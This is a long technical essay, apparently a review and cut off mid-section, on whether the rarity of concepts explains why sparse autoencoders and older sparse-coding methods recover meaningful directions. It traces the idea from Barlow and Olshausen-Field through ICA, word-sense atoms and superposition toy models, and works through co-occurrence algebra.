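# Does the rarity of concepts in the world make sparse statistics pick out meaning?

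## What the claim says and the terms it needs

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability examine the numbers inside a trained neural network to explain how it produces its outputs. A language model splits text into tokens (words or parts of words), and each layer of the network computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for each token. Each list can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension per number, so researchers look for directions in that space that correspond to properties of the text. One direction might correspond to French text and another to mentions of a dog. The space contains infinitely many directions, and researchers don't know in advance which ones are the right ones.

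Since about 2023, a popular way to find directions that stand for concepts has been to look for sparsity. Sparse methods search for a set of directions that are each active on few inputs, and from which any one activation can be rebuilt using only a handful. The procedure doesn't refer to what a direction stands for, but when people look at the results afterwards, they can say what many of the directions are about. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) lists specific tokens, grammatical structures and semantic patterns as the usual findings.

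The claim is that sparse statistics pick out meaning because the world's concepts are themselves rare. Most sentences, for example, do not mention a dog. If concepts in general are rare, then choosing directions because they are rarely active (selection by statistics) should give the same directions as choosing them because they stand for something (selection by meaning). The best-known modern source for the premise is *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022), which states that "in the natural world, many features seem to be sparse". It gives the examples that most positions in an image contain no dog head and most tokens do not refer to Martin Luther King. The paper needed rarity as one of three assumptions about the data for its small experimental networks, and used it to explain how a network stores features. The claim goes further by saying that a search for rarely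 active directions will find the meaningful ones, which could be false even if the premise is true.

### Concepts, features and latents

Here, a concept is a property of the input that a person could recognise or name, such as "mentions a dog". A feature is a property that a network represents, and researchers usually take it to correspond to a direction in the activations. The literature uses "feature" much more loosely. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists single neurons, directions and circuit nodes among the things people call features. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) traces part of the confusion to a long-standing philosophical distinction between the vehicle of a representation (the thing inside the system that carries it) and its content (what it is about). For example, a direction in activation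 space is a vehicle, and its content might be the Golden Gate Bridge. The claim about rarity needs both terms because it is the claim that a statistic of the vehicles will lead researchers to the contents.

Activation frequency is the share of inputs, or for language models the share of tokens, on which a concept or feature is active. Two concepts co-occur when they are active on the same input. Much of the trouble with the claim comes from confusing these two statistics. Two concepts can each be very rare and still appear together on most of the inputs where either appears.

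Superposition is the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them directions that overlap slightly. A space of *n* dimensions has room for only *n* perpendicular directions, but for vastly more that are nearly perpendicular. The overlap causes interference, because activating one feature looks a little like activating its neighbours. Features that are seldom active together seldom interfere. Superposition would also explain why so many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated concepts, rather than monosemantic, meaning that they respond to only one.

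If the hypothesis is right, the individual neurons are the wrong place to look, and the researcher has to recover the overlapping directions some other way. Dictionary learning is the general name for this kind of problem: find a set of directions such that each data point is approximately a sum of a few of them. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that learns such a dictionary from another network's activations. It takes an activation *x*, computes from it a much longer list *z* in which most entries are zero, and rebuilds *x* from that list:

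$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_e x + b_e), \qquad \hat{x} = W_d z + b_d$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers by zero. Each entry of *z* is a latent, and each latent has its own direction, a column of the matrix *W_d*. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) gives the standard training objective:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$$

The left-hand term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The right-hand term, the L1 penalty, adds up the sizes of the entries of *z*, and the researcher sets λ to control how much that sum counts against accuracy. Designers usually also fix the length of each latent's direction. Otherwise training could lower the penalty without making *z* sparser, by shrinking its entries and lengthening the directions to match. Some newer designs drop the penalty and keep only the *k* largest entries. Either way, the training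 signal contains only reconstruction and sparsity, so any meaning in the latents comes from the data.

The usual measure of sparsity is L0, the average number of latents active on one input. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) examined an autoencoder with about 131,000 latents and an L0 of 51, so its average latent was active on roughly 0.04% of tokens. A dense latent is active on a large share of inputs, which here means more than 10% of tokens. That threshold is about 250 times the average rate in that autoencoder.

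### Nameable, real, used

"Meaningful" is harder to define, because people use it for at least three properties of a direction. A direction is nameable if a person can look at the inputs that activate it and say what they have in common. It is real if it corresponds to a factor in the world that helped produce the data, whether or not anyone has a word for that factor. It is used if the network's later computation depends on it, so that changing it changes the output in the way one would expect from what it stands for.

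The concepts people can name may differ from the properties a network uses. Elhage and colleagues considered defining features as human-understandable concepts, but hesitated because a system like AlphaFold, which predicts how proteins fold, might discover an important chemical structure that nobody yet understands. That structure would be real, and the network would presumably use it, even though people couldn't name it. Researchers can also often train a probe (a simple classifier that reads a property off the activations) to detect a property that the network never uses. Philosophers raised this point when early studies announced that they had found a language model's "beliefs". As Williams and colleagues report, Levinstein and Herrmann replied that a state carrying the information is a belief only if it also drives behaviour that fits its content.

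Research programmes also use different standards for meaning. Causal representation learning, a neighbouring field, assumes that a definite set of hidden factors generated the data, and a method succeeds if it recovers them. This standard is meaning as reality, and for ordinary text nobody has the list of factors to check against. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) defines a feature as a structure whose activation both predicts a concept and is causally relevant to it, so it requires both a name and a use. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on the theory of deep learning, treats an SAE's latents as proposals, and separates the question of whether they have coherent examples from whether editing them changes the model's behaviour as predicted.

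The claim therefore contains several claims, and evidence for one does not necessarily support the others. Rarity could be a good guide to what people can name but a poor guide to what the network uses, or the reverse.

### What auto-interpretability scores measure

Most of the large-scale evidence concerns names, because names are easy to test. An auto-interpretability score measures how well a language model's written explanation of a latent predicts where the latent is active. The method goes back to the OpenAI study *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023). GPT-4 read passages on which a neuron was active and wrote a short explanation. It then used the explanation to predict the neuron's activation on each token in a set of passages, and the score was the correlation between the predicted and true activations.

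This "simulation" takes a lot of compute when an SAE has millions of latents, so Paulo and colleagues treat an explanation as a classifier that only has to separate contexts where a latent is active from those where it is not. In their "detection" test, a language model uses the explanation to predict which whole passages activate the latent. In "fuzzing", it predicts whether the latent is active on the marked tokens in a passage. SAEBench, a widely used benchmark for SAEs, includes a detection score of this kind.

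A high score is thus evidence that an English sentence captures when a latent is active, but it doesn't directly measure how the model uses the latent. Paulo and colleagues found a latent in Google's Gemma 2 9B that causes the model to produce words about reputation but has no simple description in terms of the input. Its detection score was 0.6. For such cases they proposed a separate "intervention" score, which tests whether an explanation fits the text the model writes after someone alters the latent.

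There are also reasons to doubt that the scores measure even nameability well. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) found that choices in setting up the scoring pipeline dominate the variance in scores. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, examined the test items. On Neuronpedia, a public website with explanations of latents, the stored fuzzing tests put more marks on the wrong examples than on the right ones, an average of 3.6 against 1.9 for GPT-2 small. A rule that is told how many marks a wrong example carries, and counts marks without looking at the explanation, got a balanced accuracy of 0.969. The language models that read the explanation got 0.838. The explanations still have some value. On passages that Chen cut at random places, one scorer's predictions correlated with the true activations at 0.331 when it had the real explanation and at 0.013 when it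 had another latent's. Chen concludes that the level of a score is weak evidence about the explanation, but does not overturn the published rankings of one latent above another.

*The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello, 2026) also raises concerns about rankings, in this case of whole SAEs. According to its theory, an SAE can have purer latents if it is allowed to use more latents per input and make larger errors. Of the pairs of SAEs trained on a Gemma model that the theory ranks, SAEBench's auto-interpretability score ranked 89% in the opposite order, compared with the 50% expected by chance. The theorem describes the best possible SAE at each setting, and trained SAEs may fall well short of it, so I read the 89% more as a reason for caution about the scores than as proof that they are backwards.

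### Why anyone has to choose the axes

We cannot tell which directions are right from reconstruction alone. If two perpendicular axes reconstruct a two-dimensional cloud of points perfectly, the same axes rotated by any angle within the plane do too. The worst case is a round Gaussian cloud, which follows the bell curve with equal spread in every direction. Rotating this cloud leaves it unchanged, so no measurement of it can distinguish one pair of perpendicular axes from another.

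Psychologists ran into this problem long before anyone analysed activations. In factor analysis, they summarise students' exam answers by a few underlying factors, then rotate the factors until they can be interpreted, for example as linguistic and mathematical ability. In *Vintage Factor Analysis with Varimax Performs Statistical Inference*, Rohe and Zeng (2020) recount the objection, which Anderson and Rubin made precise in 1956, that if the factors are Gaussian, every rotation fits equally well, so the data give no reason to prefer the interpretable one. Rohe and Zeng answer with a theorem Maxwell published in 1860, which shows that the Gaussian is the only distribution of independent variables that stays the same under every rotation. So if the factors are independent and not Gaussian, the data contain information about where the axes lie.

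Sparse variables are far from Gaussian. The relevant measure is kurtosis, the average fourth power of a variable's distance from its mean, divided by the square of its variance. It is large when most of the spread comes from a few extreme values. A Gaussian has a kurtosis of 3, and Rohe and Zeng prove that any variable that is zero more than five sixths of the time has a higher one. A concept with value 1 on 1% of inputs and 0 on the rest has a kurtosis of about 98. When such variables are plotted against each other, the data form streaks along the axes, and rotating the data moves the streaks off the axes.

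This is probably the claim's best theoretical support, but it requires independence, a condition that people tend to leave out when they talk about "rare concepts".

### Two concepts, two pairs of axes

Suppose that a network represents only two concepts, "cat" and "car", along perpendicular directions of length 1. Each concept has the value 1 when it is active and 0 when it is not. Now compare the concepts' own axes with the pair turned by 45 degrees. If *a* is the value of "cat" and *b* the value of "car", the coefficients on the turned axes are

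$$\frac{a+b}{\sqrt{2}} \quad \text{and} \quad \frac{a-b}{\sqrt{2}}$$

These are "cat plus car" and "cat minus car", which Elhage and colleagues give as examples of things that look like mixtures of features rather than features. If the coefficients can take either sign, both pairs of axes rebuild every input exactly, so the error term is zero for both and only the L1 penalty can distinguish them.

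| | Concepts' own axes | Axes turned by 45 degrees |
|---|---|---|
| L1 cost, neither concept active | 0 | 0 |
| L1 cost, one concept active | 1 | 1.414 |
| L1 cost, both concepts active | 2 | 1.414 |
| Average cost, each active on 1% of inputs, independently | 0.0200 | 0.0281 |
| Average cost, each active on 1%, both together on 0.9% | 0.0200 | 0.0156 |

With independent concepts, exactly one is active on 1.98% of inputs and both are active on 0.01%. On the concepts' own axes, the average L1 norm is 0.0198 + 2 × 0.0001 = 0.0200. On the turned axes, the norm is 1.414 whenever either concept is active, which happens on 1.99% of inputs, so the average is 0.0281. The average is clearly lower on the concepts' own axes, as the claim predicts.

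If thunder and lightning replace the cat and the car, each concept is just as rare, active on 1% of inputs, but the two are active together on 0.9%, which leaves 0.1% for each alone. The average L1 norm is still 0.0200 on the concepts' own axes, but it is only 0.0156 on the turned axes because something is active on only 1.1% of inputs. The description of the data with the lowest norm is therefore in terms of "thunder plus lightning" and "thunder minus lightning".

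The general case takes one line of algebra. If each concept is active with probability *p* and both with probability *q*, the concepts' own axes cost 2*p* and the turned axes cost √2(2*p* − *q*). The turned axes are cheaper when

$$\frac{q}{p} > 2 - \sqrt{2} \approx 0.586$$

that is, when one concept is present on more than about 59% of the inputs where the other is. Rarity has dropped out as a separate condition. Make both concepts a thousand times rarer, keep the share of joint appearances the same, and the same axes win. Rarity helps in the independent case only because *q*/*p* is then equal to *p*, so that rare concepts are automatically rare together. It is the rarity of co-occurrence that does the work, and rarity of the concepts is not enough to secure it.

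This also happens with the L0 penalty, which counts active coefficients. Its threshold is two thirds, compared with 0.586 for L1, and the thunder-and-lightning data are well past both. Zhao points out that when two concepts always appear together, no objective based on reconstruction can reliably separate them without further assumptions. Mencattini and colleagues prove related results for idealised SAEs, where joint occurrence again determines when mixed directions are favoured.

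Unlike the example, a real SAE has only non-negative latents and many more than two of them. It could keep one latent for thunder, one for lightning and a third for the pair, which would reduce the sparsity penalty from 2 to 1.414 whenever both occur. This lowers the average penalty for thunder and lightning from 0.0200 to 0.0147. For the independent concepts, a third latent lowers it only to 0.0199. With more latents, the SAE can keep the separate concepts, but the benefit of adding one for the combination still depends on how often they occur together.

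Whether a latent for thunder and lightning together would be a mistake depends on the kind of meaning we want. People have a word for the two together, and a storm is a real thing that produces both. The two-axis solution also needs "thunder minus lightning", which is much harder to defend as either a concept people use or a thing in the world.

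## Sparse codes for images and words, 1961 to 2018

Neuroscientists were arguing about sparse codes decades before anyone trained a language model. In *Possible Principles Underlying the Transformations of Sensory Messages* (1961), the Cambridge physiologist Horace Barlow proposed that the relays between the sense organs and the brain recode messages to reduce redundancy, the share of a channel's capacity that the messages leave unused. Under his simplifying assumptions, this amounts to using as few nerve impulses as possible on average, so common inputs get few impulses or none and rare inputs get many. The code can do this without losing information, just as readers of a morning paper that doesn't mention last night's sunset still know that the sun set.

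Barlow worked through the smallest case, with two input fibres and two output fibres. He called the inputs A and B, but they could be thunder and lightning, provided thunder almost never comes without lightning. The most common input, neither thunder nor lightning, produces no impulses. The rarest, thunder alone, produces an impulse on both output fibres. Lightning alone and the two together produce one impulse each. As a result, one output fibre fires when thunder or lightning occurs without the other, and the other fires whenever there is thunder. Suppose lightning occurs alone at 0.15% of moments, thunder alone at 0.05%, and both at 0.9%. The input fibres then carry 2 impulses per hundred moments on average, and the output fibres carry 1.15. So an economical code already produced a unit for "one without the other" in 1961, which is similar to "thunder minus lightning". Barlow didn't count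 this against the theory, and predicted that outputs might correspond to rather complex features of the input.

Barlow also speculated, "for entertainment only", that at the highest level of the brain very few units are active at any instant, perhaps only one. He compared this with writing, in which a skilled writer can evoke a complicated scene with about four words a second from a vocabulary of ten thousand. If a million cells sent ten impulses a second between them, each cell would fire about once a day. In 1972 Barlow turned the comparison with words into one of five "dogmas", quoted in The Information Philosopher's *Horace Barlow*. According to this dogma, perception corresponds to the activity of a small selection of high-level neurons, each matching a pattern of events about as complex as those a word symbolises. That is close to the modern claim that rarely active units stand for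 concepts, but Barlow called the dogmas speculative.

The 1961 paper contains one reason why frequency might help an animal find useful patterns. A rat that runs a maze once a day should look for the cue to the correct turn among patterns that occur very roughly once a day. By this argument, the best frequency depends on what the animal is trying to predict, so rarer isn't always better.

Barlow later gave up part of the theory. In *Redundancy reduction revisited* (2001), he noted that the two optic nerves contain about two million fibres while the first visual area of the cortex probably has about a billion neurons, so the cortex does not seem to be compressing anything. He still favoured having few neurons active at once, but now because it makes it easier to estimate how often things occur. An animal needs these estimates to learn what predicts food or danger, and they are hard to make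 if the neurons that respond to one thing also respond to many others. Ideally the neurons would also be active independently of each other, but Barlow expected this to be exceedingly difficult to achieve with so many of them.

### Measuring natural scenes

In *Relations between the statistics of natural images and the response properties of cortical cells* (1987), David Field tested Barlow's theory on photographs. He took six pictures around England and Greece, avoiding buildings and roads. He modelled the simple cells of the visual cortex as filters, each responding to light and dark stripes of a certain width and orientation in one part of the image. He then varied how narrowly the filters were tuned. With tuning like that of real simple cells, a subset of the filters could carry the information in a scene. Field pointed out that the same code would be inefficient for many other kinds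 of image, and that six photographs could not prove anything.

In a later, larger study, *What Is the Goal of Sensory Coding?*, Field (1994) measured the kurtosis of filter responses to 55 natural scenes. Kurtosis was highest when the filters' bandwidths matched those of cells in the mammalian visual cortex. Field contrasted compact codes, which describe an image with fewer units, with sparse distributed codes, which keep all their units but use only a few for any one image. Principal components analysis (PCA), for example, produces a compact code by keeping the directions of greatest variance. Field argued that the visual system is close to optimal for sparse coding but not for compact coding.

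### The 1996 experiment

Field had chosen his filters in advance. In *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code* (*Nature*, June 1996), Bruno Olshausen and Field asked whether an algorithm would learn similar filters from images alone. They used ten photographs of natural surroundings in the American northwest, each 512 by 512 pixels, and filtered them so that coarse detail, which accounts for most of the variance, would not dominate the error. They trained the algorithm on patches of 16 by 16 pixels.

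Their model treats a patch *I* as a weighted sum of small images φ, called basis functions, with a coefficient *a* for each. Training minimises

$$E = \sum_{x,y}\Big[I(x,y) - \sum_i a_i\,\phi_i(x,y)\Big]^2 + \lambda \sum_i S\!\left(\frac{a_i}{\sigma}\right)$$

The first term is the reconstruction error and the second is a sparsity penalty, as in the objective of a sparse autoencoder, and σ is a scaling constant. They used *S*(*x*) = log(1 + *x*²) for the main result and got qualitatively similar results with |*x*|, the L1 penalty of later sparse autoencoders. In probabilistic terms, the penalty can also be read as a prior belief that the coefficients are sparse and independent of each other.

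For each patch, the algorithm held the basis functions fixed and found the coefficients that minimized its objective function. After every 100 patches, it adjusted the basis functions to reduce the remaining error. It also rescaled them to keep the coefficients' variances equal. The 192 basis functions started as random values and settled after about 4,000 updates, or 400,000 patches.

The vast majority of the learned functions became short stripes of light and dark. Each occupied a small part of the patch and had its own orientation and range of scales. These are the three main spatial properties of simple cells, and no earlier learning algorithm had produced a full set of functions with all of them. The learned functions had an average bandwidth of 1.1 octaves and a length-to-width ratio of 1.3, fairly close to the values of about 1.5 and 2 for simple cells. PCA failed to produce such functions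 from the same kind of data. Its components spread across the whole patch, and they look the same if one scrambles the phases of the images, which destroys the edges.

Training raised the kurtosis of the coefficients from 7.0 to 20, with a reconstruction error of 10% of the image variance. The initial kurtosis was positive even though the basis functions were random, as Olshausen and Field noted, because the penalty pushes coefficients towards zero whatever the functions look like. Sparse activity alone is therefore poor evidence that a unit corresponds to anything. The better evidence is that the learned functions allowed much more sparsity than random ones and resembled cells that physiologists had already measured.

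### Why sparseness?

*Natural image statistics and efficient coding* (Olshausen and Field, 1996) gives the reasons for looking for sparseness. At a sharp edge, waves of many spatial frequencies line up at the same place. Correlations between pairs of pixels do not capture this alignment, so a method that uses only those correlations, such as PCA, cannot learn from it.

They demonstrated a related problem with an image of squiggly lines. They recorded the joint distribution of every pair of pixels within a radius of 8 pixels, then generated a new image with matching statistics. The new image didn't reproduce the lines, but one generated by matching the joint distribution of 3 by 3 pixel blocks did.

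This shows that the algorithm needs statistics beyond pairs, but there are many of those. Olshausen and Field chose sparseness because the energy in natural images is concentrated in compact, local structures, which suggested that a few descriptors from a much larger set could represent any given image. If so, a search for the sparsest description might find the descriptors. This last step is the one at issue in the claim about concepts. Olshausen and Field treated it as something to try, and it worked for edges.

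Sparse coding may also benefit a brain for reasons unrelated to what the units stand for. A later review, *Sparse coding of sensory inputs* (Olshausen and Field, 2004), lists four possible advantages: greater storage capacity in associative memory, easier reading by later stages of processing, lower energy use, and making the structure in natural signals explicit. Only the last is relevant to whether the units match the world, since a brain could save energy, for example, with units that correspond to nothing in particular.

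### What independent component analysis proves

Independent component analysis (ICA) assumes that several independent sources *s* mix linearly into the measurements *x* = *As*, and that the observer sees only *x*. The usual example is two people talking at once in a room with two microphones. Pierre Comon proved in 1994 that if *A* is invertible and at most one source is Gaussian, the distribution of *x* determines *A* up to the order and scale of its columns. Two or more Gaussian sources cannot be separated from one another, because of the same rotation problem that arises in factor analysis.

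The reason is that adding independent variables together generally makes the result look more Gaussian. Take two independent sources with equal variance, and let κ₁ and κ₂ be their excess kurtosis (kurtosis minus 3). Along an axis turned by an angle θ from the first source, the excess is

$$\kappa(\theta) = \kappa_1 \cos^4\theta + \kappa_2 \sin^4\theta$$

If the concepts "cat" and "car" are each active on 1% of inputs, the excess kurtosis is about 95 along either concept's axis and 47.5 halfway between them. Searching for the direction with the highest excess kurtosis therefore finds the original axes.

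But rarity isn't required. Two independent concepts that are each active on half of all inputs have an excess kurtosis of −2 on their own axes and −1 halfway between, so the right axes are again the extreme ones, this time at the low end. The L1 penalty is less general. In the example with two independent concepts and signed coefficients, it favours the turned axes once each concept is active on more than about 59% of inputs. Comon's theorem has no such limit. It requires concepts to be independent and non-Gaussian, and rare concepts are usually non-Gaussian but not independent.

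It is also a theorem about recovering sources, whatever they are. Olshausen and Field tested their algorithm on artificial images built from randomly lit single pixels, from stripes covering the whole image, and from overlapping edge-like functions. It recovered the ingredients in all three cases. A randomly lit pixel doesn't mean anything, but the algorithm found it, just as it found the edges in photographs, because it was a sparse ingredient of the data.

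An ICA algorithm will return a set of directions even if the data did not come from independent sources, but the theorem then no longer guarantees that the directions correspond to anything. Natural images are such a case, since the learned elements remain statistically dependent on one another. Even where independent sources exist, they may not be the things people would name first. For example, people might name thunder and lightning before the storm that causes both.

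### From images to word senses

Word embeddings such as word2vec and GloVe give each word a vector, which training derives from the words that appear around it. A single vector seems inadequate for "tie", which can mean a piece of clothing, a drawn match or the act of fastening something. Arora, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy*, argued that the vector is approximately a weighted sum of the vectors its separate senses would have had:

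$$v_{\text{tie}} \approx \alpha_1 v_{\text{tie1}} + \alpha_2 v_{\text{tie2}} + \alpha_3 v_{\text{tie3}} + \cdots$$

In their model of how text is generated, each weight is the share of the word's occurrences that have that sense. To test this, they replaced both words in each of many random pairs with one artificial word throughout Wikipedia, then compared the artificial word's vector with the predicted sum. For GloVe vectors, the average cosine similarity to the prediction was 0.91 with a thousand pairs and 0.77 with thirty thousand, where 1 means the same direction.

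Infinitely many sums give the same vector, so knowing that it is a sum doesn't reveal the parts. Arora and colleagues narrowed the choice by making all words share a set of about 2,000 directions, which they called atoms of discourse, and allowing each word to use only a few. An atom for clothing is useful because it helps rebuild the vectors for "shoe" and "jacket" as well as "tie". This is Olshausen and Field's method with a hard limit on the number of active elements instead of a penalty.

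To test whether the atoms matched senses that people recognise, they gave the algorithm a word and a list of senses, some belonging to that word and some to other words, and had it pick the ones that belonged. According to *Extending and Improving Wordnet via Unsupervised Word Embeddings* (2017), the method, with 2,000 atoms and five per word, did about as well as a non-native speaker with good English and clearly better than methods based on clustering.

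Faruqui and colleagues, and Subramanian and colleagues, found that the words with large values on one sparse dimension often form a semantic cluster. *xSense* (2018), a system that writes definitions for words in context, relied on this finding. A common way to measure this clustering is the word intrusion test, in which a person sees the top few words of a dimension mixed with one outsider and tries to spot the outsider. Success means that the top words have something recognisable in common, but the test doesn't cover the many words with smaller values.

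These results are good evidence that sparse methods can find nameable directions in language, but weaker evidence that rarity in the world is the reason. In Arora and colleagues' method, sparsity is a property of the vocabulary. Each word uses five of 2,000 atoms, so the average atom is part of 0.25% of words. That figure reflects how few senses most words have, not how often people talk about clothes. Rarity in the text can even make a sense harder to find, because a sense that accounts for 2% of a word's uses gets a weight of only 0.02, which the algorithm could easily leave in the error term. Arora and colleagues do suggest that the topic at a typical place in a text combines only three or four atoms. That would be sparsity of the relevant kind, but they left the implications for later work.

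The case for edges was stronger because researchers could demonstrate the structure in photographs without using sparse coding, and could also compare the learned elements with cells in the cortex. Olshausen and Field left the higher visual areas, where cells respond to more complex aspects of shape, for future work. By 2018 nobody had shown that abstract concepts such as deception or legal obligation match sparse directions the way edges do.

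## Rarity of concepts as a premise of superposition theory, 2022 to 2023

A reason to expect abstract concepts to match sparse directions came in 2022 from the superposition hypothesis, which Elhage and colleagues, a team at the AI company Anthropic and at Harvard, tested in small networks. A year later, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, used the hypothesis to justify training sparse autoencoders on a small language model. Neither paper sets the argument out as a list, but it has roughly four steps:

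1. Concepts are rare, in that any one of them is absent from most inputs.
2. A network has more useful concepts to represent than it has dimensions. Rare concepts seldom interfere with each other, so the network gains by storing many of them in overlapping directions.
3. Each activation is then approximately a sum of the directions of the few concepts present in the input.
4. A sparse dictionary trained on the activations should therefore recover the concepts' directions.

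Getting from rare concepts to sums of only a few directions takes more than rarity. If a network represents a million concepts, each active on 0.1% of tokens, then about a thousand are active on the average token. That is more than the 512 neurons in the layer that Bricken and colleagues studied. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) writes the requirement as a chain of inequalities:

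$$\text{active features} \ll \text{neurons} \ll \text{features}$$

An example about a single concept, such as dog heads, can't establish the left-hand inequality, because the inequality also depends on how many concepts the network represents.

### Evidence that concepts are rare

Besides dog heads and Martin Luther King, Elhage and colleagues give other examples to support the premise. Most positions in an image contain no curve or horizontal edge, and most tokens are not part of a clause describing music. They also point out that language models contain information about people with only a modest public presence, including several of the paper's own authors, who presumably come up less than once in a million tokens. For the general idea, they cite Olshausen and Field's work on natural images.

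They didn't count how often the concepts in a representative list occur, and they listed estimating the "feature sparsity curve" of real models as an open question. Bricken and colleagues were also cautious, calling the premise a long-standing hypothesis and saying only that the known features of language models were "suggestive of highly sparse variables". Later authors have sometimes stated the premise without that caution. *Not All Attention Is Equal*, a 2026 survey, explains superposition by saying that "natural data distributions are sparse".

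InceptionV1, an image classifier, provides some indirect support, because a larger share of its neurons is polysemantic in the later layers. The theory predicts this if later layers detect rarer things, which is plausible, since floppy ears are less common than edges. Elhage and colleagues offered this as a natural explanation but did not measure how often each layer's features occur.

### Five features in two dimensions

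To study superposition, Elhage and colleagues made their own data. Each input *x* is a list of *n* numbers, which they call features. Each feature is zero with probability *S* and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely. A small network compresses the list to *m* numbers, with *m* smaller than *n*, and then tries to rebuild it:

$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^{\top}h + b)$$

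Each column of *W* is the direction in which the network stores one feature. Training minimises the squared error on every feature, weighted by that feature's importance.

With five features and two dimensions, when the features are always active, the network stores the two most important ones in perpendicular directions and does not store the other three. At a sparsity *S* of 80%, it stores four features, as two pairs pointing in opposite directions. At 90% it stores all five, arranged as a pentagon. A version without the ReLU never stores more than two, however rare the features are.

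An even smaller case shows why. Two equally important features share one available dimension, and each is active with probability *p*, independently of the other. If the network stores one feature and always outputs the average value of the other, the expected squared error is *p*/3 − *p*²/4. It can instead store one feature as a positive number and the other as a negative number. When only one is active, the ReLU sets the other's output to zero, so errors occur only when both are active, and the expected squared error is *p*²/3. Storing both is therefore better whenever *p* is below 4/7, or about 57%. At *p* = 1%, the expected error from dropping a feature is about a hundred times that from storing both.

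The *p*² in this result comes from assuming that the features are independent. In general, the error from sharing is *q*/3, where *q* is the probability that both features are active. If the two are always active together, *q* equals *p*, and sharing produces slightly more error than dropping one of them, however rare they are. Co-occurrence is the deciding factor here too, as it was for thunder and lightning. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) later revised this account in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* by training similar networks on real word statistics, where overlap between related words can help reconstruction rather than harm it.

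The experiment is good evidence that rarity can lead a network to use superposition. It can't show that meaningful things are rare, because the researchers made the features rare by choosing *S*. The features also don't stand for anything. The network would form the same pentagon whether the third number in the list marked mentions of dogs or tokens picked by a random number generator, as long as the statistics were the same. Elhage and colleagues used synthetic data because nobody had a list of the true features of a real network.

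Rare features can share dimensions with little added error, but a network may not store a feature that is too rare. In another experiment, Elhage and colleagues started with five equally important features, each active on 5% of inputs, and made one of them rarer. Once it was about 2.5 times rarer than the others, the best solution dropped it and stored the remaining four as opposite pairs. Leaving out a very rare feature adds little to the total error. A common and important feature can get a dimension of its own.

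### Which definition of a feature mentions meaning?

The argument also depends on what a feature is. Elhage and colleagues consider three definitions, and only one of them mentions meaning.

"Toy Models of Superposition" first considers defining a feature as any function of the input. Under this definition, features cannot be mostly rare, because every feature active on 1% of inputs has a counterpart, its absence, that is active on the other 99%. The paper rejects the definition for a different reason, that it counts mixtures such as "cat plus car" as features.

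The definition that does mention meaning is that features are the human-understandable concepts present in the input. The paper rejects it because it fits the examples of dogs and Martin Luther King but not the AlphaFold example. It also only partly solves the problem of absences, since people understand "does not mention a dog" and the definition has to rely on the word "present" to exclude it.

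"Toy Models of Superposition" settles on a third definition of a feature, as a property of the input to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron, and warns that this definition is slightly circular. The definition doesn't mention meaning or rarity, so researchers would have to examine the neurons of large networks to find out whether features are meaningful or rare. They have done this for curve detectors, but they can't do it for most features of language models, because those features appear only in superposition, if at all.

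Superposition theory is about whatever networks represent, but the evidence for rarity comes from things people can name. The toy experiment cannot test whether these are largely the same.

Bricken and colleagues found another problem with relying on dedicated neurons. They trained networks in which only one neuron could be active at a time, which rules out superposition, and many neurons were still polysemantic. They explain this with a network that has a single on-off neuron and four equally common contexts, A to D, each followed by its own token. If the neuron fires only in context A, the network predicts perfectly there but gives three tokens equal probability in the other contexts, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. A polysemantic neuron that fires in both A and B lowers the loss to ln 2, or about 0.69, because the network then divides its prediction between only two tokens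 in every context.

So making the network itself sparse is not enough to give its neurons clear meanings. Bricken and colleagues argue that sparse autoencoders avoid this problem because they are trained to minimise squared error in the activations instead of next-token loss.

### From sparse sums to a dictionary

If activations are sums of a few concept directions, then finding those directions is a fairly standard sparse coding problem, according to Elhage and colleagues, although they expected it to be a major engineering challenge for large models. One reason for optimism was compressed sensing, a branch of mathematics that shows how to recover a long list of numbers from far fewer measurements when most of the numbers are zero. However, compressed sensing works out which directions are active when the directions are already known, while an autoencoder also has to find the directions.

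*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), lists several other assumptions that this step needs. Each feature must be a single direction with a strength, rather than, say, a circle of directions for the days of the week. The features must be sparse enough for the method, the data must determine one set of directions, and the features must be represented in the layer under study.

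*On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) studies an idealised autoencoder without an L1 penalty, on independent features whose directions never overlap positively. It proves that the autoencoder recovers the features fully as sparsity *S* approaches 1, when almost no input has two active features. At lower sparsity, the autoencoder can get their values wrong. For example, if two features with values of 1.0 and 0.8 point in opposite directions, they mostly cancel, and the autoencoder outputs 0.2 for the first and 0 for the second.

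Autoencoders in practice are far from this limit. The one Paulo and colleagues examined averaged 51 active latents per token. The theorem gives a sufficient condition, so autoencoders may also work in less extreme cases, but it doesn't guarantee this. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) found that when features are correlated, an autoencoder with too low an L0 can fail even if the features' directions are perpendicular.

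### Testing the conclusion on a language model

Bricken and colleagues provided the first large body of evidence for the conclusion. They trained a transformer (the usual kind of language model) with only one layer on 100 billion tokens of the Pile, a public text collection. They then trained sparse autoencoders on 8 billion activations from the transformer's 512 neurons. The autoencoders' dictionaries ranged from 512 to 131,072 latents, and most of the analysis concerns one with 4,096.

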